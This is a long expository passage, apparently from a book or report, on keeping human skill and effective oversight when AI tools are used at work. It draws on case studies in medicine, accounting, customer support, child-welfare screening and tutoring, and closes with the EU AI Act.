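A team that starts measuring after the software arrives can't tell whether a weak result is new. If a dosimetrist needs four hours to make a plan by hand, she may have slowed down or may always have taken that long. Measurements from before then also help to show who is affected, as in the Japanese study, which grouped doctors by their earlier detection rates.

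Clinics could use the Polish method of switching the software off on dates that staff do not choose, but they should introduce the software at different times in different places. All four Polish centres introduced it within three weeks of each other, so there was no centre without AI for comparison. For example, two centres could start in January and two in July. If unassisted detection fell by 6 percentage points at the first pair and by 4 at the pair still waiting, the software could account for only about 2 of the 6 points.

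The clinic would need about 810 unassisted colonoscopies in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 22 per cent. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the earlier period, so the clinic could use such figures to judge a team but not a single doctor.

Okumura and colleagues tracked performance over time using CUSUM (cumulative sum). In the simplest version, a clinic that expects a detection rate of 28 per cent adds 0.28 to a running total after each colonoscopy without an adenoma and subtracts 0.72 after each one with an adenoma. The total stays near zero if the rate holds. If the rate falls to 22 per cent, the total rises by 6 per 100 examinations on average. Chance alone typically moves it by about 4.5 over the first 100, so the clinic should wait for a few hundred examinations before drawing conclusions. It should also adjust the expected rate for each patient's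 age, sex and reason for the examination. Otherwise, a change in the mix of patients will look like a change in the doctors' performance.

Unaided work may be worse for patients. If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points, as in the randomised trials, a clinic that switches it off for a tenth of its colonoscopies will miss adenomas in about 8 more patients per 1,000. Observational studies have often found no such benefit, but a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' facilities did, according to Calafiore (2026) in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, and allow simulation as an alternative to unaided routine work. Tests on recordings put no patient at risk and give every doctor the same cases, although doctors may search more carefully in a test than usual.

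For treatment planning, a hospital could choose 40 past cases before it installs the software and have each dosimetrist plan ten of them by hand. It would record how long each plan took and how many alternatives the dosimetrist considered, and have specialists rate the plans without knowing who made them or when. Six months later, each dosimetrist would plan ten other cases of similar difficulty. The hospital could also include a few software plans with deliberate flaws to measure how often the flaws are caught.

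The works department can measure its starting level of skill with little extra work. While its classifier is still in ask mode, the clerk types categories without help, so experts only need to check a random sample of them. RadPlan and the colonoscopy software arrived already trained and started making suggestions immediately, so a hospital that buys such a system has to measure its staff's skills before installation.

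## Accountants, support agents and trainees: what remains when the system is removed

In 2015, an accounting firm in northern Europe scrapped software its accountants had used for seven years, and found that the accountants could no longer do all of their work without it. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) call the firm AccComp in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*. They discovered the case by accident in November 2016, when they were asking staff about automation in general and three experienced accountants said they were struggling with work the software used to do. Over the next four years, the researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, including managers at the software's supplier.

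### Seven years of fixed-asset accounting

Fixed-asset accounting tracks the remaining value of a company's machinery, vehicles and buildings. It is difficult in AccComp's country because the accounts and the tax return may write off the same item at different rates. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. Its accounts write off €10,000 a year, while the tax rules allow a quarter of the remaining value each year. After one year the tax return has deducted €15,000 more than the accounts, and after two years €23,750 more. If the accountant doesn't record this difference every year, somebody will later have to trace the mismatch through years of entries.

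In 2008 AccComp introduced a program for this task, which the paper calls FAMSyst. The accountants entered the price of each item and chose a depreciation method. FAMSyst calculated the rest and produced a report laid out like the tax form. It also drafted answers to questions the tax agency might ask. Updates kept it current with changes in the law. Its output was formally only a suggestion, since the accountants were legally responsible for every report, but they sent the reports on without checking them.

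In 2015 the managers wanted one accounting system for the whole company. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, which FAMSyst had always recorded automatically. One accountant admitted that they hadn't really known they needed to do it. AccComp had to call in consultants from FAMSyst's supplier to find the missing amounts and correct the tax reports.

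### The loop between reliance and skill

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the seven years before the removal as a loop. The work is a burden, so the accountants rely on the program. Because it makes no mistakes, they see no cause for concern and pay less attention to the work. They forget what they knew and don't learn what is new, so doing the work themselves would be harder, and they have more reason to rely on the program.

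The accountants became less attentive in three ways. They stopped following what FAMSyst did with their figures, and one with 15 years at the company said "you didn't have to think about anything at all". They stopped keeping up with tax law, and another recalled not paying attention during internal training. They also stopped checking the finished reports. When the tax agency had a question, a third pasted in the answer FAMSyst proposed.

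A second feedback loop involved the managers. FAMSyst saved time and did no visible harm, so they saw no need to enforce the training meant to preserve the staff's skill. One accountant, whom they had appointed as the expert, attended outside courses and taught the others. The courses were optional for everyone else, and nobody tested what they knew. The expert was unhappy about the decision to drop FAMSyst and left soon afterwards.

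The researchers adapted both loops from a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden". A quick remedy relieves the symptom but weakens the slower cure, as when someone drinks coffee instead of sleeping. FAMSyst offered some of the slower cure, because it could explain how it had processed each item, but the accountants rarely opened the explanations. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think their availability may even have increased reliance on the system, by reassuring the accountants that they could look things up.

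For seven years the reports were correct, so nobody had an obvious reason to look for a problem. Before FAMSyst, the tax agency often queried errors and unclear entries, and the accountants routinely answered. Once the errors disappeared, most of the queries stopped, and the accountants lost their only regular test of whether they understood their own figures. The head of the unit, who knew the work well, asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from and was surprised to hear that they came from the FAMSyst report.

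An audit sample would have revealed the accountants' loss of skill, but only if someone had used it to assess them as well as the software. If the accountants had worked through a few client files without seeing FAMSyst's figures, most disagreements with the software would have been their own mistakes. A manager who cared only about the software's accuracy would have seen a good result and missed the loss.

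The loop is a plausible reconstruction, but it rests mainly on what people remembered once the trouble had started. Nobody had measured the accountants' skill in 2008 or in 2015. The researchers later showed their model to professional accountants, who found it understandable and relevant to their work, but this doesn't test whether one step causes the next. Two of the accountants had joined around the time the department adopted FAMSyst. They knew the standard cases but had never learned the harder ones as well as their senior colleague, so part of the apparent loss reflects skills they never had.

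The accountants recovered their skills slowly. They reopened old client files in an offline version of FAMSyst and used exported spreadsheets to try to work out how it had reached its figures. They also studied its manual and the tax regulations, and the company made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving. They were lucky to have the old program to learn from, because a company that rents its software online may lose access the day the contract ends.

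AccComp may still have gained more from FAMSyst than it lost. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the accounting manager considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard. The case study doesn't report how many hours FAMSyst saved or how many the recovery took, so it can't show whether the software saved time overall.

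### Support agents during outages

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, found signs of the opposite effect in customer support. They studied 5,172 agents at a business software company that was introducing an AI assistant. During customer chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. With it, agents resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30 per cent, while the best gained almost nothing and the quality of their work fell slightly.

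The agents could have achieved all this just by copying suggestions. To see whether they had learned anything, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at outages of the assistant, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. In one, on 10 September 2020, an engineer running a load test crashed the system, and for a while almost no chats received suggestions. The researchers compared the length of chats during outages with their length before the agents had the assistant.

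Chats were 10 to 15 per cent shorter than before agents had the assistant when the system was working, and 15 to 25 per cent shorter during outages. Losing the assistant is unlikely to have made agents faster, so chats during outages probably differed in some other way, and the researchers warn that outages were rare and not necessarily random. The change over time is more informative. Agents who had used the assistant for three months were faster during an outage than they had been before they had it, whereas those who had used it for one month were hardly faster.

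During outages, agents who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely from the start had shorter chats than before, but agents who often ignored them did not. If three months of experience alone explained the improvement, both groups should have improved. Learning from the suggestions is therefore a reasonable explanation. However, the agents chose how closely to follow them, and those who were open to suggestions may also have been quicker to learn from customers or colleagues.

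The outage data also cover only speed. They don't show whether the agents solved the customers' problems, so some of the shorter chats could have been worse.

Crowston and Bolici (2025), in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, count the same study as evidence of deskilling, because a novice with the assistant can work at the level of a more experienced agent. They use "deskilling" to mean that the job demands less skill, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether the worker has gained skill. Both can happen in the same call centre, where new agents may know more than before while the company has less reason to pay for experience.

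### Why both results can hold

The accountants and the support agents used their systems very differently.

| | Accountants | Support agents |
|---|---|---|
| Part left to the worker | Entering data and forwarding reports | Conducting the whole conversation |
| Work without the system's answer | Almost none | 30 to 40 per cent of chats |
| Feedback | Tax agency queries, which became rare | The customer's next message |
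| Time with the system | Seven years | Mostly five months or less |
| Evidence about skill | Errors and memories after the removal | Length of chats during outages |

The second row may matter most. Even on a normal day, the assistant made no suggestions in a third or more of the chats, and agents followed only 38 per cent of the suggestions they received. They therefore had constant practice working without it, alongside the assisted work. This practice was unplanned, but it resembles the scheduled manual work in the monitoring experiments. FAMSyst handled every client, so the accountants had no such practice.

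The agents also had more to gain. A new agent can learn from a good reply that she could not have come up with herself, but someone who already knows the answer learns little from it. The best agents followed more and more suggestions even though their quality had slipped, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that these agents may rely on the assistant too much in the long run. Their study has very little data beyond the fifth month, and at that point AccComp's accountants were still delighted with FAMSyst too.

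In *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, Tsipursky (2026) suggests that whether AI help builds or erodes skill depends on what people have to do with it. A support agent who adapts a suggestion, sends it and sees how the customer reacts gets useful feedback, while a student who copies a complete solution skips the practice. He presents this as a hypothesis, since neither of the studies he compares, one of support agents and one in a school, tested it directly.

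In an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly varied the help students received with mathematics problems. Some had a chatbot that could supply answers, some had an AI tutor that guided them through the problems, and some had no AI. Compared with the students who had no AI, the chatbot group scored 48 per cent higher in practice but 17 per cent lower in a later exam without help. The tutor group scored 127 per cent higher in practice and about the same in the exam, so guidance seems to have prevented the harm without measurably improving learning.

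### Programmers and factory workers in training

AccComp's experts had once done the work by hand, but someone starting a job today may have AI help from the first day. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied this situation with 52 programmers, mostly junior engineers, who had all used Python at least weekly for a year. None of them knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The researchers randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. Everyone completed two coding tasks with Trio and then took a quiz on debugging, reading code and the library's concepts.

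According to Anthropic, programmers with AI took about 23 minutes to do the tasks and those without it about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the quiz, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent (p = 0.01). The AI group's score was therefore 17 percentage points, or about a quarter, lower, though later papers often describe this as a 17 per cent reduction.

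The gap was widest on the debugging questions. The Decoder reports that programmers without AI ran into far more errors specific to Trio, and apparently understood the library better for having dealt with them. This is a problem for companies that expect junior staff to supervise coding agents, because much of that supervision is debugging. Staff who learn with AI may have a low catch rate from the start, even before complacency reduces it.

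Screen recordings showed how people in the AI group had worked. Those who delegated all the coding finished somewhat faster but learned less than those who asked the AI for explanations, or who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that the random assignment establishes only the average effect of having AI. Participants chose how to use it, and a programmer keen to understand Trio may both ask better questions and do better in a quiz. The researchers also sorted a few dozen people into six patterns of use, leaving only a handful in each.

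In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without it, while people who had not asked solved 3.86. This gap may partly reflect initial ability, because people who find the puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help. The study therefore estimates each person's initial ability separately from the later change.

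Other experiments have found conflicting average effects. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains went mainly to people who had used the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains when it was removed. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

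People who asked the AI for explanations therefore tended to learn more, even across studies with opposite main results. These comparisons could all share the same flaw, because people chose how to use the AI. Students in the school experiment did not choose, and its results combined with these comparisons make a fairly good case for giving trainees hints and explanations instead of finished answers.

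A company can also limit how much of the task the system does. *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect*, a 2024 manufacturing study by Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues, starts from the premise that highly automated systems help as long as they work, but leave operators slower and less accurate at detecting defects when they have to step in. The study concludes that partial automation during training led to better motivation, engagement and skill acquisition. It draws on self-determination theory, which holds that people are more motivated when they feel competent and in control of what they do.

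Motivation matters because trainees who lose interest also practise less. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes a study in which students who could get AI help whenever they wanted learned less and practised less than the others. The researchers recommend alerts that mark an important decision without proposing an answer. A works department could train a new clerk similarly, with software that highlights key words in each report and suggests categories only once her own answers are good enough.

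### A model of investment in fallback skill

Practice takes working time, and the company may never need the skill it preserves. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models this trade-off mathematically. A firm has an AI system and a worker who is less productive than the system when the system works. In each of two periods, the firm chooses a level of engagement, which is how much of the work passes through the worker, on a scale from 0 to 1. More engagement lowers output now but raises the worker's skill later, and the skill erodes without engagement.

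The model separates progress in AI's capability, which is how much the system produces when it works, from progress in its reliability, which is the probability that it works. A failure is any period in which the AI can't do the job alone, so a manager's decision to scrap the software would count as one. By that definition, FAMSyst was less reliable than its users thought. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that managers withdraw a program, the chance that they withdraw it within seven years is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent.

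The need for a fallback depends on how reliable the system is. Suppose keeping a worker in practice takes 100 hours a year, and her skill saves the firm 1,000 hours of delays and corrections if the system fails that year. Practice then saves time on average if the probability of failure is above 10 per cent. If a better system lowers that probability from 20 to 5 per cent, the firm saves time on average by letting her skill fade, although a failure would do as much damage as before.

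In the full model, reliability also affects how much the worker learns. Singh and colleagues assume that she learns most from a system that usually works but occasionally fails. If it never failed, she would have no reason to stay ready, and if it failed constantly, the firm would rarely use it. Engagement can therefore be highest at intermediate reliability. A firm whose system is improving from a poor start may have reason to involve its workers more for a while, then less.

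If workers can't leave, the firm should involve its least skilled workers most. Their skills are furthest below the AI's, so they have the most to learn, and involving them improves the firm's fallback the most.

The economist Gary Becker argued that a firm has little reason to pay for skills a worker can take elsewhere. In the example, if the worker has an even chance of leaving before her skill is needed, the firm can expect to save only 500 hours, and practice is worthwhile for the firm only when the probability of failure is above 20 per cent.

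Singh and colleagues add that the chance to build skill may attract workers to a firm. They assume that pay for similar jobs is largely standardised, so firms compete through what a job teaches. This matters most for workers just below the AI's level. Additional skill is worth more to them in the labour market, and the firm loses little output by involving them because they are nearly as productive as the system. When workers can change jobs, the firm's priorities can therefore reverse, so that it invests most in its strongest workers below the AI's level and leaves the weakest with less practice. If workers care only slightly about what a job teaches, Becker's effect dominates and the firm invests less than it would if they couldn't leave.

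Once workers can move between firms, greater AI capability has a different effect in the model, giving a firm more reason to keep its workers involved. Workers learn more from a system that is further ahead of them, so a firm with a more capable AI can offer a more instructive job. Greater capability does not change how often the firm needs a fallback.

Whether people learn more from a more capable system depends on how they use it. The model treats engagement as a single variable that covers closer review, more work by hand and more cases passed on to the worker. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that these activities are not interchangeable. A trainee who reviews finished code all day may count as highly engaged and still not learn to debug. The firms Singh and colleagues cite as examples use more specific measures, such as requiring a minimum number of cases without AI before a worker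 gets access to it. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they turn to AI.

The model's conclusions follow from its assumptions, and nobody has yet tested them against the behaviour of real firms. One assumption is that employers will keep paying for unaided skill, which is uncertain if they all come to rely on similar systems. The model also covers only one worker at a time, so it can't help a firm decide whether to keep ten people moderately skilled or two highly skilled. AccComp had relied on one expert, who resigned just as the others needed to relearn the work.

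## Child-welfare screeners and tutors: what lets workers check and override

A worker who has kept her skill still has to notice when the system is wrong and have the authority to overrule it. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had to notice and overrule errors more often than intended between August 2016 and December 2017, because a fault caused the county's new risk tool to show them many wrong scores.

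### Wrong scores at the Allegheny hotline

Child-welfare screeners take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate (screen the case in) or not (screen it out). The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) uses public records, such as earlier reports and criminal histories, to predict whether the county will remove each child from home and whether somebody will report the child again. It turns each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the screen also shows a "mandatory screen-in" flag, but the worker can still screen the case out if a supervisor approves.

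The fault was in database queries that returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs. After the county discovered it, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers had seen with recalculated ones. It would be unethical to deliberately show workers wrong scores about real children, so this was a rare chance to study how they responded to them.

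*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later reanalysis of the data by the same researchers, covers 10,946 referrals from this period. The score on the screen was too low in 53 per cent of them, too high in 24 per cent and right in 22 per cent, though it was off by more than five points in only a tenth. More than two-thirds of the cases that should have carried the flag did not. Some of the mismatches had another cause, because the people involved in a case and their roles can change after the first call.

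The table gives the share of cases that workers screened in, according to the 2020 paper.

| On the worker's screen | Recalculated score | Screened in |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Higher than shown | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |
| Flag | All flagged cases | 66% |
| Flag | Too low for a flag | 57% |

Among cases with a score of 11 to 15, workers screened in the underestimated ones about twice as often as the others, whereas a worker who relied only on the score would have treated both groups alike. The investigations largely supported their decisions. The county offered services to more than half of the underestimated families it investigated, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

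The reanalysis makes this result harder to interpret. Even among cases with the same recalculated score, workers screened in the underestimated ones more often than the correctly scored ones. A low displayed score can't have caused this. The fault evidently affected riskier cases more often, and the workers saw the risk. The study therefore shows that workers used information besides the score, but it can't show how often they caught wrong scores.

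Workers found the flag harder to resist than the score. They followed it less often when it was wrong than when it was right (57 per cent against 66), but the reanalysis found only 41 wrongly flagged cases, so the 57 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Workers also seemed more likely to screen in a wrongly flagged case than a comparable case without a flag, and these investigations less often led to services. Fogliato and colleagues see a hint of automation bias here, though the effect did not meet their standard for statistical significance. It would fit the meta-analysis by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in which the losses were most likely when automation moved from analysing information, as the score does by summarising records, to choosing an action, as the flag does.

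### Information, authority and practice

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers coped, but they can't test any of them with their data. The workers had information from outside the tool. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, where the figures that had reached the tool as zeros were still correct.

Later fieldwork at the same office shows how screeners used this information. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. In one case, a father's record seemed to have pushed up the score, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described a visiting relative who might be dangerous. Screeners also discounted repeated reports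 from parents fighting over custody, which can raise the score without any new danger to the child.

GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by researchers who studied the tool, describes a worker who dismissed a ten-year-old prison sentence as irrelevant. Such judgements may help explain why workers narrowed the racial gap in a study by Fogliato and colleagues. With the tool's help, workers screened in 62 per cent of referrals involving Black children and 53 per cent of the others. If the tool alone had screened in the same number of referrals, the shares would have been 66 and 51 per cent. The smaller gap came from what workers added to the score, since they followed the score equally closely for both groups, but it doesn't prove that their individual decisions were better.

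The AFST gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of inputs might have exposed the fault, because a worker could have seen that the tool treated a family with a long history as having none. But workers might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

Withholding the reasons also caused problems. The county deliberately told workers little about the model so that they wouldn't manipulate its inputs, and they formed their own theories about how it worked. One screener told the researchers that the allegations had no effect on the score, then watched it rise when she added new ones. A screener who believes this will correct the score for allegations it already includes. Secrecy did not fully prevent manipulation either, since one worker admitted to holding back on allegation types that might raise the score unfairly.

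Workers also had the authority to screen in a case whatever its score, but they needed approval to screen out a flagged one. This made an underestimated risk easier to correct than a wrong flag, which may partly explain why the evidence of correction is stronger for low scores.

Finally, many of the workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, a question nobody has answered. By the time of the fieldwork, only four of the nine screeners said they had ever done the job without the tool.

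Workers who ignore every score also avoid following wrong ones, so independence alone is a poor goal. In Allegheny, workers did use the tool. After its introduction, they screened in 77 per cent of the cases whose recalculated score called for a flag, up from 65 per cent, and fewer of the other cases. The share of investigations that led to services or reopened an earlier case rose from 25 to 33 per cent.

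Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found less use of scores in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. When a score contradicted their decision, they said the algorithm relied too much on the past or didn't know the context, and they seldom changed their minds. They may often have been right, but these objections apply to almost any score, so they don't help identify the wrong ones.

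### Pressure against overriding

Workers can become less free to override a tool even when the rules stay the same. Several of the workers Kawakami and colleagues interviewed knew that the county's analysts met monthly to discuss how often staff had overridden the flag. Nobody had given them a limit on overrides, but in some months they felt they had made too many. Some said they occasionally followed the tool against their own judgement so that nobody could accuse them of not using it.

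This moved the problem to caseworkers, who have to investigate every case that is screened in. They sometimes complained to a supervisor about visits they considered pointless, and she found it hard to explain why those cases had been screened in because caseworkers don't see the score.

Overriding the flag also took more work than agreeing with it, because workers had to write down why they overrode it. The tool's designers wanted this step to make people think and to collect comments on possible errors, but workers found it tedious. Workers who commented on the tool often heard nothing back. In some replies, workers were told why the score was right after all, and a few found the replies hostile. Some stopped commenting, and workers believed they now disagreed with the tool less often than before.

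In the fault period, a falling override rate could have meant better scores, more timid workers, or both. A manager who looked only at the rate would see progress even if workers had just become more timid. The fieldwork shows that workers can lose confidence in their right to override a tool even while they distrust it. It relies on 13 people's accounts of their own behaviour and doesn't show how many decisions the pressure changed.

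### Eight tutors and an AI learning assistant

Much oversight work is dull and has lower stakes than child welfare. In the study by Faas and colleagues, eight tutors in a university statistics course spent three months reviewing conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymous conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. At that minimum, the tutors would review about 480 conversations in twelve weeks, while the course produced 2,493 interactions.

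The tutors could choose when and how to work, and the workload was manageable. They disliked reading long chats about the same exercises and writing the same comments about the same faults. One felt that a tutor's job was to help students, not review chats.

In week nine, the researchers changed the interface. Tutors could now filter conversations, for instance by length, and choose the ones they found interesting. They could also share a conversation with other tutors, save one for later, message a student, and receive feedback on their own comments.

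Tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best. The filter made the reviews less monotonous, though some tutors still wanted to comment on a whole group of similar chats at once. Sharing gave them a sense of community, and they had already been passing anonymised chats around privately. They said little about the save button. The messages to students connected tutors with them less than the researchers had hoped, probably because the students were anonymous and couldn't reply.

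A filter that lets tutors choose the most interesting conversations makes their work more interesting, but the share of faults they find is a poor estimate of the share in the other conversations. The course would still need an audit sample.

The tutors' comments changed the assistant only once, so the tutors could not tell whether commenting made a difference. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before exposing students to any changes. In week nine, the researchers summarised the main themes in new instructions that told the assistant to keep explanations short and give away less in its hints. At least one tutor noticed the change, but nobody could trace it to a particular comment, and later comments had no visible effect.

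The tutors also lacked an agreed standard. One noticed that he had objected to something in one chat and to its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show tutors where they disagree, but someone responsible for the course must decide how the assistant should behave. Otherwise, two careful tutors can undo each other's work.

Seven of the eight tutors rated their sense of mastery higher after the changes. But all except one rated their connection to other people the same or lower, even though they had praised the sharing page. The tutors used the new features together for only about three weeks, and there was no comparison group. The study measured how they experienced the work, so it can't show whether the filter or the sharing page helped them find more faults.

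### Answering before seeing the suggestion

Psychologists have tested a more direct way of making people think by having them decide before they see the system's answer. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025), people in earlier experiments followed wrong advice significantly less often when they decided first than when they saw the recommendation and an explanation at the start, but they liked deciding first less. Fogliato and colleagues call the evidence on such measures mixed.

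Answering first also takes time. Suppose the works department's classifier is right on 90 per cent of reports and the clerk on 95 per cent, and their errors are independent. On about 14 per cent of reports, exactly one of them is wrong and they disagree. On another 0.5 per cent both are wrong, and we assume nobody notices. If the clerk spends a second minute on each disagreement and settles four in five correctly, the cost rule gives these totals.

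| Arrangement | Minutes lost per report |
|---|---|
| The clerk classifies the report alone | 2.00 |
| She reviews a suggestion and catches 80% of errors | 0.70 |
| She reviews a suggestion and catches 14% of errors | 2.02 |
| She answers first, then settles disagreements | 1.80 |

Having the clerk answer before she sees the suggestion is slightly better than having her work alone or confirm suggestions without reading them. If she already reads suggestions carefully, answering first more than doubles the loss. The table leaves out the value of practice and of independent training data, but having her answer first on a sample of reports may be enough to provide both.

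Workers who answer first can still change their minds. In Anthropic's experiment, analysts often dropped a stated preference when the agent argued against it. But the department would at least have a record that the clerk had changed her mind.

The Allegheny screeners did something similar informally. They researched a family before they ran the tool, and some bet on the score, like the physicists who bet on RadPlan's output. This may have helped them notice an odd score, although guessing the tool's score isn't the same as forming an opinion about the child.

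### Contrasting the system's answer with the worker's

Most systems that give explanations list the reasons for their own answer. Buçinca and colleagues cite experiments on a range of tasks in which people given such explanations still followed wrong advice too readily. They also cite work in which the explanations didn't improve people's skill, even when the explanations contained facts worth learning.

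A contrastive explanation says why the system chose one answer over the answer the person was likely to give. If the clerk tends to take any water on the road for a blocked drain, the software might write "water main rather than blocked drain, because it hasn't rained for three weeks". The method of Buçinca and colleagues has four steps:

1. One model chooses an answer.
2. A second model predicts what an average person would choose.
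3. The software finds the points on which the two answers differ.
4. A language model explains those points in ordinary language.

They tested it with 628 people who recommended exercises. Some participants had no AI, others got ordinary explanations, and the rest got explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with a predicted human answer, a random alternative or the participant's own first answer.

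In that experiment, explanations that contrasted the AI's answer with the one the person was predicted to give improved people's unaided skill significantly more than ordinary explanations did, and people's decisions with the AI were no less accurate. The advantage over contrasts with a random alternative was only marginally significant, so some of the benefit may come from comparing any two options. People who answered first were no more accurate and learned no more than those who saw the predicted contrast straight away, and they felt less competent and less in control.

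The experiment measured only short-term learning. It also gives little reason to expect contrasts to help a worker catch the system's errors, because a wrong answer can come with an equally fluent contrast. Someone also has to build and maintain the model that predicts people's answers. The works department could train one on the reports its clerk classified in ask mode, but it would need fresh unaided answers to keep the model up to date.

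### Showing confidence

A worker who can't read every report would benefit from knowing which suggestions are doubtful. Suppose the classifier makes 1,000 suggestions, 900 with a confidence of 0.99 and 100 with a confidence of 0.6. If it is well calibrated, 9 of the first group and 40 of the second are wrong. A clerk who has time to read 100 reports and catches 80 per cent of the errors in them will stop about 4 errors if she picks reports at random and 32 if she reads the doubtful ones.

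The same display can also lead the clerk to trust wrong answers. Fogliato and colleagues cite experiments in which people's reliance on a system varied with both the accuracy they observed and the accuracy they had been told to expect. If the 900 suggestions marked 0.99 are right only 95 per cent of the time, 45 are wrong, and the high score gives the clerk a reason not to check them. Showing confidence scores improves decisions only if somebody keeps checking that the scores match the system's actual accuracy.

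A confidence estimate from the model would probably not have helped in Allegheny. A model that receives a zero in place of a long family history cannot detect that the history is missing, and any confidence estimate would have been based on the same zero. Workers needed the original records to see that something was wrong.

### Allowing people to undo

An undo function reduces the loss from an error only if somebody notices the error in time. In the works department, a wrong dispatch wastes 20 minutes. Suppose cancelling it early reduces the loss to 4 minutes. If somebody notices half of the errors in time, the average loss falls to 12 minutes, and the confidence above which acting wastes less time on average than asking falls from 0.95 to about 0.92. If somebody notices only one in ten, this threshold hardly changes. A manager who lets the system act more often because its actions can be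 undone is therefore relying on people to keep watching it.

Control can also increase trust without improving results. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people knowingly accepted less accuracy in return for some control over an algorithm's output. Those studies were about changing an output, which is similar but not identical to undoing one.

Many decisions can be only partly undone. Allegheny County can investigate a family after a second call, but it can't undo what happened to the child between the calls or take back an unnecessary visit. Workers have to check such decisions before they take effect, as a programmer does when reviewing an agent's plan before the agent carries it out.

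### Recording overrides and answering them

Workers in both studies gave feedback without learning what became of it. Some hotline workers stopped commenting. The tutors continued because it was part of their job. They valued the comments they received on their own feedback but wanted them more often. The evidence that unanswered forms annoy people is better than the evidence that replies improve decisions, which is weak because neither study was an experiment on replies.

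A useful reply would tell the worker what happened as a result. The county might remove the jailed father from the calculation, or explain that the score already includes the type of allegation. Replying would take staff time, but not an enormous amount. In the fault period, the tool flagged about 55 of the analysed referrals a month and workers overrode roughly a third, so the county would have needed to write fewer than 20 replies a month. Correct scores would have produced about three times as many flags and perhaps 40 to 50 overrides a month.

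It is harder to find out whether an override was right. When a worker screens a case out, nobody visits the family, so the county learns of a mistake only if something else brings the child to its attention. The county could have an experienced screener audit a sample of cases by deciding them without seeing the score or the first worker's decision.

The sample should include cases in which the worker followed the tool. In Allegheny, only workers who overrode the flag had to explain their decision, and the monthly meetings counted only overrides. Workers who followed a wrong flag didn't have to explain or answer for it, so agreeing was always safer. If the county reviewed both kinds of decision, workers would have as much reason to question a wrong flag as to follow a correct one.

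## The EU AI Act: what the law requires of human oversight

Allegheny County set its own rules for how screeners could overrule its risk tool. In the European Union, the AI Act sets some of these rules for systems it classes as high-risk. It places most duties on the provider, which develops a system and releases it under its own name, and some on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A hospital that buys detection software is a deployer, while a city that builds its own classifier is both. These duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so no court has interpreted them yet.

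### Which workplace systems are high-risk

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, not just on whether people use it at work. A system can qualify in two ways. The first is by being a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent assessment under other EU laws, as many medical devices do. Colonoscopy software and planning systems like RadPlan would probably qualify this way. The second is by being intended for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists exam scoring, credit scoring and tools for managing workers as examples of high-risk uses.

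The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) interpret these rules but are not binding. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, in employment they cover decisions about promotion and dismissal, the monitoring and evaluation of workers, and the allocation of tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits. Workers include freelancers and platform workers as well as employees.

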